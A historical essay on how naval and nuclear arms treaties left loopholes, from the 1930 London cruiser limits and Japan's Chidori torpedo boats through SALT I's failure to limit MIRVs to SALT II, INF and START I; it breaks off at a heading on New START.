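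Britain's return to light cruisers also had two causes, the treaty and the age of its fleet. According to figures the First Lord gave in Parliament (Hansard, 1930), Britain had laid down no cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less since 1918, while Japan had laid down thirteen and the United States eight. The treaty let Britain complete up to 91,000 tons of new cruisers by the end of 1936, and its limit on heavy cruisers meant that these would have 6-inch guns. But the Royal Navy's many wartime cruisers were wearing out by then, and it would have needed to replace them with or without a treaty.

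### Warships under 600 tons

The three navies did not have to count surface warships of 600 tons or less, whatever their speed or armament. A ship of up to 2,000 tons was also exempt if it had no torpedoes, could not exceed 20 knots and carried only a few guns. These conditions ruled out anything like a destroyer.

In 1931 Japan wanted a class of 1,000-ton destroyers but lacked the treaty tonnage for it. *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, a Japanese accident study in the Failure Knowledge Database, reports that the navy decided to build torpedo boats small enough to be exempt and use them as destroyers near the coast. The Chidori class was required to displace 600 tons, reach 30 knots, have a range of 3,000 miles, and carry three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes. Weapons took up 22.7% of the displacement, according to Navypedia.

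The builders saved weight on the hull and engines with light alloys and welding, while the guns and torpedo tubes sat high on the deck. When a ship leans, the water pushes back harder on the low side and keeps it upright, but this effect weakens as the ship's centre of gravity rises. After the launch of *Chidori* in April 1933, the shipyard found that the ship was 30 tons too heavy and its centre of gravity 30 centimetres higher than planned. In trials that autumn, it rolled more than 30 degrees in a moderate turn at 28 knots, and the crew called off the sharper turns as too dangerous. The yard attached bulges to the sides of the hull, and the navy accepted *Chidori* after it passed a second set of trials.

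*Tomozuru*, the third boat, joined the fleet in late February 1934. In the early hours of 12 March it was returning from a night exercise in rough weather. It carried a full load of torpedoes but little of the fuel and water that would have added weight low in the hull, and the waves came at almost the same rhythm as its natural roll. It capsized, and 100 of the crew died. An inquiry blamed the lack of stability, and the navy reviewed all its ships and rebuilt many. The rebuilt Chidori boats had smaller guns and about half their former range. Japan cancelled the sixteen it had not yet begun and turned to the larger Ōtori class, which displaced 840 tons and was therefore no longer exempt.

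France and Italy built torpedo boats of about the same size, with fewer weapons. Neither country had accepted a limit on destroyers, so they may have been preparing for one or just wanted small boats.

A second disaster is weaker evidence that treaty limits made ships unsafe. On 26 September 1935 a typhoon caught part of the Japanese fleet during manoeuvres and tore the bows off two large destroyers, *Hatsuyuki* and *Yugiri*. *Mogami*'s welded bow, which had been wrinkled since the ship was new, began to give way. Kobayashi, in *The 4th Fleet incident*, explains that naval architects of the time calculated a hull's strength for waves twenty times as long as they were high. The typhoon's waves were only about ten times as long as they were high, which raised the stress on the forward part of the destroyers by 69%. He partly blames the Washington Treaty for making the navy pack more weapons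 into each hull. But the two destroyers belonged to a class in service for seven years, and no treaty limited destroyers when Japan designed them. The navy was already overloading its ships by choice, perhaps to make up for having fewer battleships, and it would probably have built some weak ones whatever was agreed in London.

### The escape clause

The treaty limited every category for three navies but left other navies free to grow. Britain had the most to fear, because it had to match France and Italy in Europe as well as Japan in Asia. Article 21 therefore let a member build beyond its limits if a country outside them built ships that, in its opinion, materially affected its security. The member had to announce how much extra tonnage it needed and give its reasons. The other two could then make a proportionate increase in the same categories.

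Such a clause makes a limit easier to sign because nobody has to fear being trapped, but it also lets an outsider start a race among the members. Hall describes a chain in which the Soviet navy threatened Germany's, Germany's threatened France's, and France's threatened Britain's. French and Italian cruisers, destroyers and submarines multiplied in the early 1930s, but Britain did not use the clause because the United States and Japan could then have built more too, and it feared upsetting the balance with them. Hall adds that Britain and the United States used such clauses later, when they wanted to rearm.

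Germany was outside these treaties as well. The peace settlement of 1919 limited its large warships to 10,000 tons but allowed them much bigger guns than a Washington cruiser could carry. Germany therefore built the "pocket battleship", which Hall calls the ultimate treaty-evading cruiser.

### The treaty of 1936 and Japan's exit

In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice to end the Washington Treaty. When the powers met in London a year later, Japan asked for the same maximum fleet size as Britain and the United States. They refused, and the Japanese delegation left in January 1936.

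The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty on 25 March that did not limit numbers or total tonnage. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows how carefully the three governments had studied the ways navies got around earlier limits. They agreed to build no more heavy cruisers until 1943, and no light cruisers above 8,000 tons, which would have ruled out another *Brooklyn*. They also banned new capital ships below 17,500 tons for the same period, so none of them could build a pocket battleship or any other ship between a cruiser and a full-sized battleship. Each government had to announce its building programme every year and give the details of each ship four months before starting work on it.

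These rules were sensible, but almost all of them had an escape clause. A member could resume building large cruisers if it thought another country was building too many. It could exceed most of the size limits if an outsider did so first, and could suspend the treaty in wartime. The treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but allowed 16 if Japan or Italy had not accepted the limit by April 1937; Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose.

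Britain then made separate agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union to bring them under the same rules, but had to relax some of them to get the two countries to sign. Germany was allowed five heavy cruisers. The Soviet Union was allowed seven cruisers with 7.1-inch guns and could build what it liked in the Far East. Both countries signed in July 1937, the month the main treaty came into force, so the pause in heavy cruisers had exceptions from the start. Hall concludes that these agreements "permitted their signatories to do what they wished".

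Japan told the British in 1936 that it was satisfied with existing types of ship. That May it denied a rumour that it was designing a giant battleship. In November 1937 it laid down *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the size the treaties had allowed.

### Did closing the gaps work?

A hopeful reading of these years is that each new limit left a smaller and less important loophole. The small craft and the carriers support this reading. Four Chidori boats totaled a little over 2,000 tons, about 2% of Japan's destroyer allowance, and the navy then found that it could not build a seaworthy boat of this kind under 600 tons. The carrier *Ryūjō* was a single ship. By contrast, the same three navies had laid down 38 heavy cruisers from 1922 to the end of 1930 in the gap left by the Washington Treaty.

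By Hall's figures, Britain and the United States kept their cruisers, destroyers and submarines at almost exactly the old levels for the first four years, well below the treaty maximum. They did not build up to the limit partly because governments expected the next conference to lower it. Hall admits that Hoover and MacDonald might have kept their navies small without any treaty.

The Mogami class is the main evidence to the contrary. Japan designed the ships to become heavy cruisers and later converted them, so they were not a lesser substitute for the heavy cruisers it gave up.

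On a darker reading, the tighter limits helped destroy the whole system by angering Japan. Hall gives this reading considerable support. The army, the navy and the nationalists united against the 1930 treaty and turned the dispute over it into a constitutional crisis. To get the treaty ratified, the government promised the navy more money, the kind of bargain Scoville later saw in Washington. The civilian cabinet then lost control of the navy, and by 1932 the liberals were out of power. After 1930 no Japanese delegate could safely compromise.

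However, the treaty was generous to Japan in tonnage. Hall reckons that while it lasted, Japan had more cruisers than the United States and more submarines than either rival. The Japanese resented being held to any ratio at all, as they had been since 1922. The depression was also strengthening the nationalists by the time of the treaty, and Japan's expansion in China from 1931 had causes that no naval agreement could have removed. Hall thinks the treaties hastened the split in Japanese politics, which seems about right.

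Closing the cruiser gap in 1930 probably also made the treaties harder for the Japanese navy to accept. Heavy cruisers had made the battleship ratio more tolerable, and the London treaty applied the same ratio to them. A gap that weakens a treaty can also be the reason one party tolerates it, in which case closing the gap may do more harm than leaving it open. Japan's building programmes of 1931 and 1934 suggest the navy's reluctance. They appeared to comply with the treaty, but the navy scheduled many of the ships for completion in 1937, just after the limits would expire.

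## SALT I and the growth in warheads per missile

While the naval treaties left whole types of ship unrestricted, SALT I capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and both countries went on to put more warheads on their missiles. The Soviet Union had about 1,300 modern land-based missiles in 1972 and about 1,400 in 1985, but the number of separate targets they could attack rose from about 1,300 to about 6,100.

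### How a MIRVed missile works

A ballistic missile burns its main engines for the first few minutes of flight and coasts the rest of the way. On a MIRVed missile, a small steerable platform carries the warheads after the main engines drop away. It turns, adjusts its speed slightly and releases a warhead, which falls to its target, then repeats these steps to send the next warhead towards a different target.

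An earlier design, the MRV, scattered two or three warheads around a single target. Norris and Cochran (1997) point out in *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* that many tables count these warheads as one because they cannot hit separate targets.

The American Minuteman III carried three separately aimed warheads. The Poseidon, a submarine missile, could carry ten, according to the Naval Submarine League. The first Soviet missiles with separately aimed warheads carried four, six or eight, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), a study based on Soviet archives.

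Putting several warheads on each missile favours the side that fires first. Suppose two countries each keep 1,000 missiles in silos. The attacker aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has an even chance of destroying it, so on average one silo in four survives.

| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 1,000 | 200 |
| Silos attacked | 500 | 1,000 |
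| Silos destroyed | 375 | 750 |
| Missiles the attacker has left | 0 | 800 |
| Missiles the other side has left | 625 | 250 |

With single warheads, the attacker disarms itself and leaves its enemy with 625 missiles. With ten warheads per missile, each missile threatens five silos, and the attacker finishes with more than three times as many missiles as its enemy. In general,

silos destroyed per missile fired = (m ÷ k) × [1 − (1 − p)^k]

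where m is the number of warheads on each missile, k is the number aimed at each silo, and p is the chance that one warhead destroys the silo. With k = 2 and p = 0.5, this comes to 0.375 × m. An attacker with one or two warheads per missile uses up more missiles than it destroys. With three it destroys slightly more than it uses, and with ten it destroys nearly four for every one it fires.

The same missile is also a tempting target, because an attacker can destroy its ten warheads with two. In a crisis, each government therefore has a reason to fire before it loses its missiles, and knows that the other does too.

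In the late 1970s, American critics of arms control warned that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90% of America's land-based missiles by firing only 210 of its own. The United States had 1,054 silos, and aiming two warheads at each would take 2,108 warheads, or about 210 missiles carrying ten each. Podvig found that American intelligence had overrated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. He estimated that the Soviet force was barely as capable of destroying silos in 1991 as American analysts had believed it was ten years earlier. Even a perfect attack would have left the United States with its submarines at sea and many of its bombers. Fear of such an attack still helped persuade the United States to build two new missiles, the MX and Trident II.

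### What the agreement limited

The part of SALT I that covered offensive weapons was the Interim Agreement, which was to last five years. Its text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), gives no total for land-based intercontinental missiles (ICBMs). Article I only forbids either country to start building more fixed launchers for them after 1 July 1972. The numbers in the treaty are for submarines, and they are in the protocol:

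| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers (no number in the text) | 1,054 | 1,618 by American estimate |
| Submarine launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

To go above its starting level, a country had to retire an older launcher for each new one.

The agreement's text gives no figure for Soviet ICBMs, so later writers disagree about the number. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) gives 1,607 without explanation, while the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives 1,618. The larger number matches March 1973 testimony by Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, reprinted in NATO's *Published Material Related to Nuclear Defence* (1973). Moorer counted 1,527 launchers in service in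 mid-1972, about 60 small silos under construction and 31 large ones. His total was an American estimate of what the Soviet Union could finish building, not a ceiling it had agreed to.

The agreement did little to restrict what went into a silo. Article IV allowed both countries to modernise and replace their missiles. They could not convert light-missile launchers into heavy-missile launchers or enlarge a silo by more than 10–15%. But the Soviet delegation refused to define a heavy missile, so the United States could only announce its own definition. The agreement also did not limit bombers or cruise missiles.

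### Why the negotiators counted launchers

Each country was to use its own satellites and radars to check the other's compliance, and Article V barred both from interfering with these systems or hiding weapons from them. Satellite photographs can show a silo but not how many warheads its missile carries. Flight tests are easier to observe, but once a country has tested a missile with several warheads, outsiders cannot tell which of its silos contain that version.

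At a meeting of American officials on 17 July 1969, recorded in the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*, R. Jack Smith of the CIA said everyone agreed that the United States could not verify a ban on deploying MIRVs by its own means. Inspectors on Soviet territory might have been able to verify one, but the Soviet Union had always treated inspection as spying. John McCloy, a veteran adviser on disarmament, recalled that earlier U.S. administrations had studied what inspections they would accept at home and found themselves reluctant in many respects. They avoided the embarrassment of admitting this because the Soviet Union refused inspection.

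Even launchers were sometimes hard to count. In mid-1972, the United States believed the Soviet Union had 42 modern missile submarines finished or under construction, while the Soviet Union said 48 because it included sections that shipyards were building elsewhere.

A ban on testing MIRVs would have avoided most of these problems, because neither country would trust a missile it had never flown. McCloy's advisory committee and several government science advisers thought the United States could monitor such a ban without inspectors. The ban would have worked only if both sides agreed to it before either had finished its tests. Michael Krepon's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) concludes that verification was a minor reason for leaving MIRVs out of SALT I, and that hard-liners in both capitals wanted the freedom to build them.

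### The failed ban

President Lyndon Johnson approved the American MIRV programme in January 1965, and the first test took place on 16 August 1968. Arms talks were due to start that autumn, but Johnson could not go ahead after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia. Raymond Garthoff, later a member of the American delegation, thought Johnson would have been ready to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and missile defences.

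When Nixon took office in January 1969, there was still some time to limit MIRVs. By June the United States had tested Minuteman missiles with MIRVs seven times and planned 21 more tests over the next year. The Soviet Union had not tested any MIRVs. Gerard Smith, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who later led the American delegation, proposed a freeze called "Stop Where We Are". It would have halted the building of ICBM launchers and banned both MIRVs and missile defences.

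At the meeting on 17 July, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked why the government should prefer a broad agreement to a limited one. Smith answered that if some weapons remain unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels", and "might fool yourself that you have accomplished something". He added that a broad ban would expose cheating sooner, since any new missile would be a warning. Kissinger repeated the argument accurately when he summed up the disagreement. The Joint Chiefs rejected any option that included a MIRV ban, and the Pentagon's civilian officials would accept one only under strict conditions they had not yet worked out.

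Smith's agency also calculated that 400 Soviet SS-9s, which were much larger than the Minuteman, could deliver 3,200 warheads against the American silos if each carried eight. It expected the Soviet Union to be able to do this by 1978. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, agreed in June 1969 that a ban was in the American interest, but he had changed his mind by September.

Nixon would not let Smith propose the freeze. In October 1969 he told Kissinger that MIRVs were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on". When preliminary talks opened in Helsinki in November, Smith had no authority to raise MIRVs, and the Soviet delegates did not raise them either.

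Congress was pressing for a ban, however, and in April 1970 each side offered one:

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

The United States had been testing MIRVs for almost two years. Its proposal would have stopped the Soviet Union from starting tests, while letting American factories keep producing warheads in case the agreement collapsed. The Soviet proposal would have banned production but let Soviet engineers catch up in testing, and the United States had no way to verify the production ban. Kieninger argues from American documents that Nixon and Kissinger designed their offer to satisfy Congress and fail in the negotiations, and that they added inspections because they knew the Soviet Union would refuse them. The contents of the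 offer fit his reading. Soviet motives are much less clear, but an offer that permitted testing and excluded inspection was not a serious attempt at agreement either.

McCloy complained to Nixon that this course "almost insures a new round of arms competition". The Americans completed their tests that summer, and the first Minuteman III missiles went on alert on 19 August 1970. A test ban would now have left only the United States with a proven weapon. Smith kept looking for a way to restrict MIRVs, hoping that a ban on missile defences would remove the main public argument for them. Nixon was still refusing to propose a ban on missile defences in July 1971.

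### Redirection as an aim

Three weeks after the Moscow summit, Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the agreement had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where the United States had a significant advantage. He expected the American lead in warheads to last for the agreement's five years, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs too. Smith had used the same prediction to argue for banning MIRVs.

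On 7 June 1972, Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, compared the two arsenals in a letter meant to reassure Ronald Reagan, then the conservative governor of California. The agreement let the Soviet Union have far more missiles, but Haig wrote that America's 1,710 missiles carried about 5,900 warheads, against about 3,700 on the Soviet side. Norris and Cochran later estimated that the Soviet Union had only 2,550 strategic warheads at the end of 1972, including those on bombers. Haig may have included weapons not yet deployed, or counted each warhead in a cluster separately. By either estimate, the United States was well ahead in warheads.

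John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that people who want arms control usually have one of three aims: to reduce armaments, to make the balance of forces more stable, or to gain an advantage over the other side. Those who seek advantage regard an agreement as a temporary tool in a long competition. They may use it to delay the contest until a better moment, or to shift it to an area that suits them, for example from the number of weapons to their quality. A state may therefore already want to redirect the competition when it signs a treaty.

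Maurer applies his theory to the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, but the record on MIRVs fits it at least as well. In May 1969 Kissinger described the American objective as an agreement that preserved "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". The Soviet Union was adding launchers quickly while the United States was adding none, so a freeze on launchers would halt only the Soviet buildup. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, describes the higher Soviet ceiling as compensation for American advantages in warheads, accuracy and MIRV technology.

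The gap in the agreement was deliberate, as it had been with cruisers in 1922, but it does not seem to have been part of a master plan. Johnson's government had begun the MIRV programme with no such treaty in mind, and Nixon told Kissinger shortly before the summit that he "couldn't care less" about SALT. Kissinger seems to have wanted to keep MIRVs and still sign a treaty, and found that a limit on launchers allowed him to do both.

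The other side can copy this strategy. Moorer warned in March 1973 that the Soviet Union could considerably narrow the American lead without breaking the agreement. The Soviets began flight tests of MIRVs that summer and deployed their first the next year. Their missiles were larger than the American ones and had room for more warheads.

### Launchers and warheads, 1970 to 1985

These are the land-based forces of both countries at the end of each year:

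| Year | US ICBM launchers | US ICBM warheads | Soviet ICBM launchers | Soviet ICBM warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,054 | 1,306 | 1,254 | 1,300 |
| 1971 | 1,054 | 1,516 | 1,308 | 1,300 |
| 1972 | 1,054 | 1,726 | 1,293 | 1,300 |
| 1973 | 1,054 | 1,936 | 1,251 | 1,300 |
| 1974 | 1,054 | 2,041 | 1,166 | 1,200 |
| 1975 | 1,054 | 2,251 | 1,264 | 1,700 |
| 1976 | 1,054 | 2,251 | 1,416 | 2,500 |
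| 1977 | 1,054 | 2,251 | 1,416 | 3,200 |
| 1978 | 1,054 | 2,251 | 1,416 | 3,600 |
| 1979 | 1,054 | 2,251 | 1,416 | 4,400 |
| 1980 | 1,054 | 2,251 | 1,398 | 5,500 |
| 1981 | 1,054 | 2,251 | 1,398 | 5,500 |
| 1982 | 1,049 | 2,246 | 1,398 | 5,800 |
| 1983 | 1,040 | 2,242 | 1,398 | 5,900 |
| 1984 | 1,030 | 2,231 | 1,398 | 6,000 |
| 1985 | 1,020 | 2,220 | 1,397 | 6,100 |

The American warhead figures come from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, compiled by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. They cover the stockpile, so they include roughly a hundred spares. The Soviet launcher figures are Podvig's and leave out 209 older launchers, which the Soviet Union could exchange for launchers on submarines. The Soviet warhead figures are approximate. They are Podvig's number of missiles of each type multiplied by the number of warheads that type carried,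 counting a cluster as one warhead and leaving out empty silos.

The Soviet Union passed the United States in land-based warheads in 1976, four years after SALT I. By 1985 it had more than four warheads per launcher, while the United States had about two. The Soviet total was still far below the 14,000 ICBM warheads projected in some intelligence estimates for the mid-1980s.

The table understates the American growth, because most of it was at sea. By mid-1976 the United States planned to have 496 Poseidon and 160 older Polaris missiles on submarines, and 550 Minuteman IIIs and 504 single-warhead missiles on land. That force could carry almost 7,300 separately aimed warheads on the same 1,710 launchers, an average of more than four per launcher.

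Kissinger's forecast was correct for the five years he had specified. Norris and Cochran estimate that the Soviet Union had about 4,500 warheads on missiles and bombers at the end of 1977. The Pentagon still put the United States ahead by 9,200 to 5,000 at the start of 1979, but two years later its figures were 9,000 to 7,000. Norris and Cochran count nearly 10,000 Soviet strategic warheads by 1985. The American lead in technology gave the United States several years of superiority, but American leaders then faced a Soviet force they found more threatening than the old one.

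### Did SALT I cause the growth?

Critics of SALT I often conflate three claims: that it caused MIRVs, that it made them more valuable, and that it missed a chance to stop them.

SALT I did not cause MIRVs, since both countries' programmes predate the agreement. The United States was already deploying MIRVs in 1970. Soviet designers began work on the eight-warhead R-36M in 1969 and on the other two MIRVed missiles in 1970, according to Podvig's data. The Soviet programmes followed a bitter argument in Moscow, known as the "small civil war", over whether to keep missiles useful mainly for a first strike or to build ones that could survive an attack. The government chose multiple warheads in hardened silos.

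The United States had several reasons for MIRVs besides the treaty. Extra warheads could overwhelm the defences that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. They also let planners aim at more targets, including missile silos, and cost much less than new missiles. The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted each country to a very small defence, which removed most of the need to overwhelm one, but the MIRV programmes continued as before. Krepon concludes that the main motives were the growth of the Soviet force and the wish to attack military targets.

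The American numbers barely support the more plausible claim that SALT I made MIRVs more valuable because they strengthen a missile force without adding launchers. The United States had stopped adding ICBM launchers in 1967, five years before the agreement. American officials noted in *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) that the country had no active programme for submarine missiles when the talks began, apart from putting MIRVs on Poseidon. In the same notes, written in the month of the summit, they already expected Minuteman III to roughly double the number of Minuteman warheads, which then rose from 1,000 to 2,100. The United States therefore built about what it had planned, and the agreement did not redirect its efforts because it took away no launchers that the country had intended to build.

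The limits may have constrained the Soviet Union more. According to the same notes, it was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years, with more than 1,000 missiles. The agreement limited it to 62 submarines and 950 missiles. There was probably less growth to prevent on land, where the number of modern Soviet ICBM launchers had almost stopped rising by 1971. Even the notes say that "Perhaps the Soviets did not intend to go above present numbers".

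A limit on launchers can also reduce the number of warheads. If the Soviet Union would otherwise have built another 200 silos and filled them with six-warhead missiles, SALT I prevented 1,200 warheads. In that case, the agreement increased the total only if it led to more than 1,200 extra warheads on the remaining launchers. Nobody knows whether it did. The early start of the Soviet programmes suggests that most of the growth would have happened anyway, so the total may well have been slightly lower with the agreement than without it.

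The claim that SALT I missed a chance to stop MIRVs has the strongest support. A MIRV test ban could have been monitored until the summer of 1970, and the Senate had voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging an immediate halt to the deployment of new strategic weapons. Smith had heard that lower-level Soviet officials were saying the two countries could quickly agree on such a ban, though he dismissed this as probably "irresponsible chit-chat".

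However, Soviet leaders had good reasons to refuse. In 1964 they had rejected an American proposal for a freeze because they were behind, and in 1969 they were behind in MIRVs. When Kissinger proposed in May 1973 to ban further tests of land-based MIRVs, which would have left only the United States with them, Brezhnev flatly rejected it. By then the United States had a finished weapon, so his answer is weak evidence of what he would have said four years earlier. A ban in 1969 was possible but probably would not have happened, even with a president who wanted one.

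SALT I's failure to limit MIRVs was a missed chance rather than a case of redirection, because the two governments would have deployed them even without an agreement. SALT I looks much worse compared with the broader agreement that Smith wanted than with no agreement at all.

The agreement may still have made a later ban on MIRVs harder to negotiate. McCloy had warned Nixon in June 1970 that such a ban might no longer be negotiable once it was separated from the rest of the package. The Soviet Union wanted limits on missile defences, and the United States wanted the Soviet build-up of launchers to stop. Both got much of what they wanted in 1972, which left the Americans with less to trade for limits on MIRVs. Kieninger writes that by 1974 the Nixon administration had nothing left to offer. Kissinger even considered giving up the new B-1 bomber or the Trident submarine to win Soviet concessions.

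### Kissinger's regret

Kissinger's view had changed by March 1973, when he privately predicted "an unbelievable strategic problem" if the two countries put no limits on Soviet MIRVs. He added that equal numbers would not help, because they would make it "a first strike world again". Late in 1974, after provisionally agreeing with the Soviet Union to limit the number of missiles with MIRVs, he told reporters that he wished he had considered "the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully in 1969 and 1970".

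Krepon does not believe Kissinger, and argues that he and everyone else involved knew that many more warheads, vulnerable silos and a faster arms race would follow. The minutes of July 1969 support Krepon, since they show that Kissinger heard Smith's warning and repeated it to the room. Kissinger may still have misjudged the timing, knowing that the Soviet Union would eventually have MIRVs but not expecting it to have more of them on land within six years.

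In his 1979 memoirs, Kissinger defended the decision and called MIRVs "our counterweight to the growing Soviet numbers". Laird made a similar case in 1985, writing that MIRVs were the only feasible answer to the Soviet build-up because Congress was hostile to defence spending and MIRVs were cheap and needed no new launchers. This is a reasonable defence of building MIRVs while the Soviet force was still growing, but a weaker one of refusing to seek a ban, because Smith's proposal would have stopped the Soviet build-up as well.

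William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, accepted in 1987 that the refusal to ban MIRVs had damaged American security. He called it the key decision in the history of SALT I. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a MIRV ban and tight limits on missile defences, and then persuaded the Soviet Union to agree.

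## From SALT II to New START: limiting warheads as well as launchers

SALT I was due to lapse in 1977, and both governments wanted a longer agreement to replace it. In October 1974 Brezhnev offered Kissinger a ten-year deal allowing the Soviet Union 2,400 missile launchers and bombers and the United States 2,200. *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, puts the American programme at only 1,976. Kissinger thought that reaching even 2,200 would mean keeping obsolete weapons or buying expensive new ones for no good purpose. He still pressed for equal numbers, because he expected Congress and the voters to object to a lower American ceiling.

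President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok that November and agreed on 2,400 each, of which up to 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. The 2,400 ceiling was 424 above what the United States planned to have, so it required no cuts to the American programme. Doty (1975), in *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I*, pointed out that both sides could go ahead with most of the weapons they were planning, and that the limits would not constrain either side until it reached them.

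Ford told his advisers that the ceiling was lower than the intelligence estimates of what the Soviet Union would build without an agreement. He may have been right, but some American forecasts of Soviet warheads in those years turned out much too high.

The Vladivostok terms did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Firmage and Henry calculated in *Vladivostok and Beyond* (1975) that the Soviet Union could increase its land-based warheads from 1,410 to 6,700 or more by 1985. It actually had about 6,100 that year.

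James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, had wanted to count throw weight instead. Throw weight is the load a missile can carry towards its targets, so it determines how many warheads the missile can hold and how powerful they can be. The largest Soviet missiles had eight times the throw weight of a Minuteman III. A cap on total throw weight would have restrained MIRVs however each side arranged them, but the Soviet Union rejected one version of such a cap in the summer of 1974, and the Vladivostok terms did not include one. When Ford's advisers reviewed those terms in December, they mentioned cruise missiles and a possible build-up in weapons the terms did not cover only in passing.

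### SALT II

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* sets a limit of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each country, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Of these, up to 1,320 could be launchers for missiles with MIRVs or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Up to 1,200 could be launchers for missiles with MIRVs, and up to 820 of those launchers could be on land.

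The treaty also limited warheads per missile for the first time. A country could not put more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had already tested on that type. It could introduce one new type of ICBM, with at most ten warheads, and its submarine missiles could carry at most fourteen each. So that compliance could be checked from outside, the treaty counted every launcher of a type built and tested for MIRVs as a MIRV launcher, even if the missile inside had a single warhead.

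These limits still left a great deal of room. This is what a country could have had if it used each missile sub-limit in full:

| | Vehicles | Most warheads on each | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles with MIRVs | 820 | 10 | 8,200 |
| Submarine missiles with MIRVs | 380 | 14 | 5,320 |
| Bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 120 | 28 on average | 3,360 |
| Total | 1,320 | | 16,880 |

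The practical maximum for missiles was lower, because many existing types had been tested with fewer than ten warheads. But even the American arsenal, the larger of the two, had only about 9,200 strategic warheads at the start of 1979.

The cap of ten warheads per missile may have limited the Soviet arsenal more than the ceilings did. The Soviet Union had about 300 missiles with eight times the throw weight of the three-warhead Minuteman III. Each could in principle have carried 24 warheads of the Minuteman's size, so holding them to ten could have prevented some 4,200 warheads. This is an upper estimate, because Soviet warheads were heavier and nobody knows whether Soviet planners wanted so many.

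SALT II favoured air-launched cruise missiles by counting the 120 bombers in the table rather than their 3,360 cruise missiles. The Vladivostok terms had counted each air-to-surface missile with a range above 600 kilometres as a separate unit under the 2,400 ceiling, although the two sides then argued over whether and how to count cruise missiles. On a strict reading of those terms, the cruise missiles alone would have exceeded the ceiling.

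American interest in these missiles predated the treaty, however. In 1977, two years before signing it, Carter cancelled the new B-1 bomber and chose to put cruise missiles on old B-52s. This was cheaper, and the aircraft could fire from outside the reach of Soviet air defences.

The United States never ratified SALT II. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended the treaty's chances of ratification, but Carter and then Ronald Reagan agreed to comply if the Soviet Union did the same. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, says both countries honoured the terms until 1986. That November the United States exceeded the 1,320 limit by equipping one more B-52 with cruise missiles. So at least one SALT II ceiling eventually limited what the United States wanted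 to build.

### The INF Treaty

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them.

The INF Treaty's ban did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, so either country could put a cruise missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres on a destroyer but not on a lorry. The treaty was narrower in this respect than a temporary protocol to SALT II, which had barred both countries from deploying such missiles on land or at sea.

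Russia later built the Kalibr, a naval missile of this kind, and in 2015 fired it from the Caspian Sea at targets in Syria. This may be a case of redirection, but navies have their own uses for long-range missiles, and the United States had deployed its similar Tomahawk at sea before the INF Treaty was signed.

The exemption also helped Russia break the ban. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 that the treaty let a country test a sea- or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land. Russia tested its new 9M729 missile at long range from a fixed launcher and at short range from a mobile one. Together, the tests let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied that the missile could fly that far, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

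### START I

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, or START I, was the first to cap the total number of strategic warheads. The US State Department's *START Treaty* limits each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, with no more than 4,900 of those on missiles. It also limits the total throw weight of each side's missiles to 3,600 tonnes, the kind of limit Schlesinger had wanted seventeen years earlier.

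The limit of 6,000 applied to "attributed" warheads. The two governments agreed on a number for each existing type of missile, and every missile of that type counted as carrying that many. A new type generally counted as carrying the largest number tested on it. Engineers could have evaded this rule by releasing six warheads in a test and then having the platform perform the maneuvers for releasing four more, so the treaty counted those maneuvers as warheads too.

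A country could lower the warhead count for a few missile types by removing warheads. If it removed more than two from each missile, it had to destroy the platform that released them and fit a new one, which made it harder to put the warheads back in a crisis.

START I was much more lenient with bombers. It counted most American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads each and most Soviet ones as eight. Any other nuclear bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs it carried.

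### New START and the bomber rule

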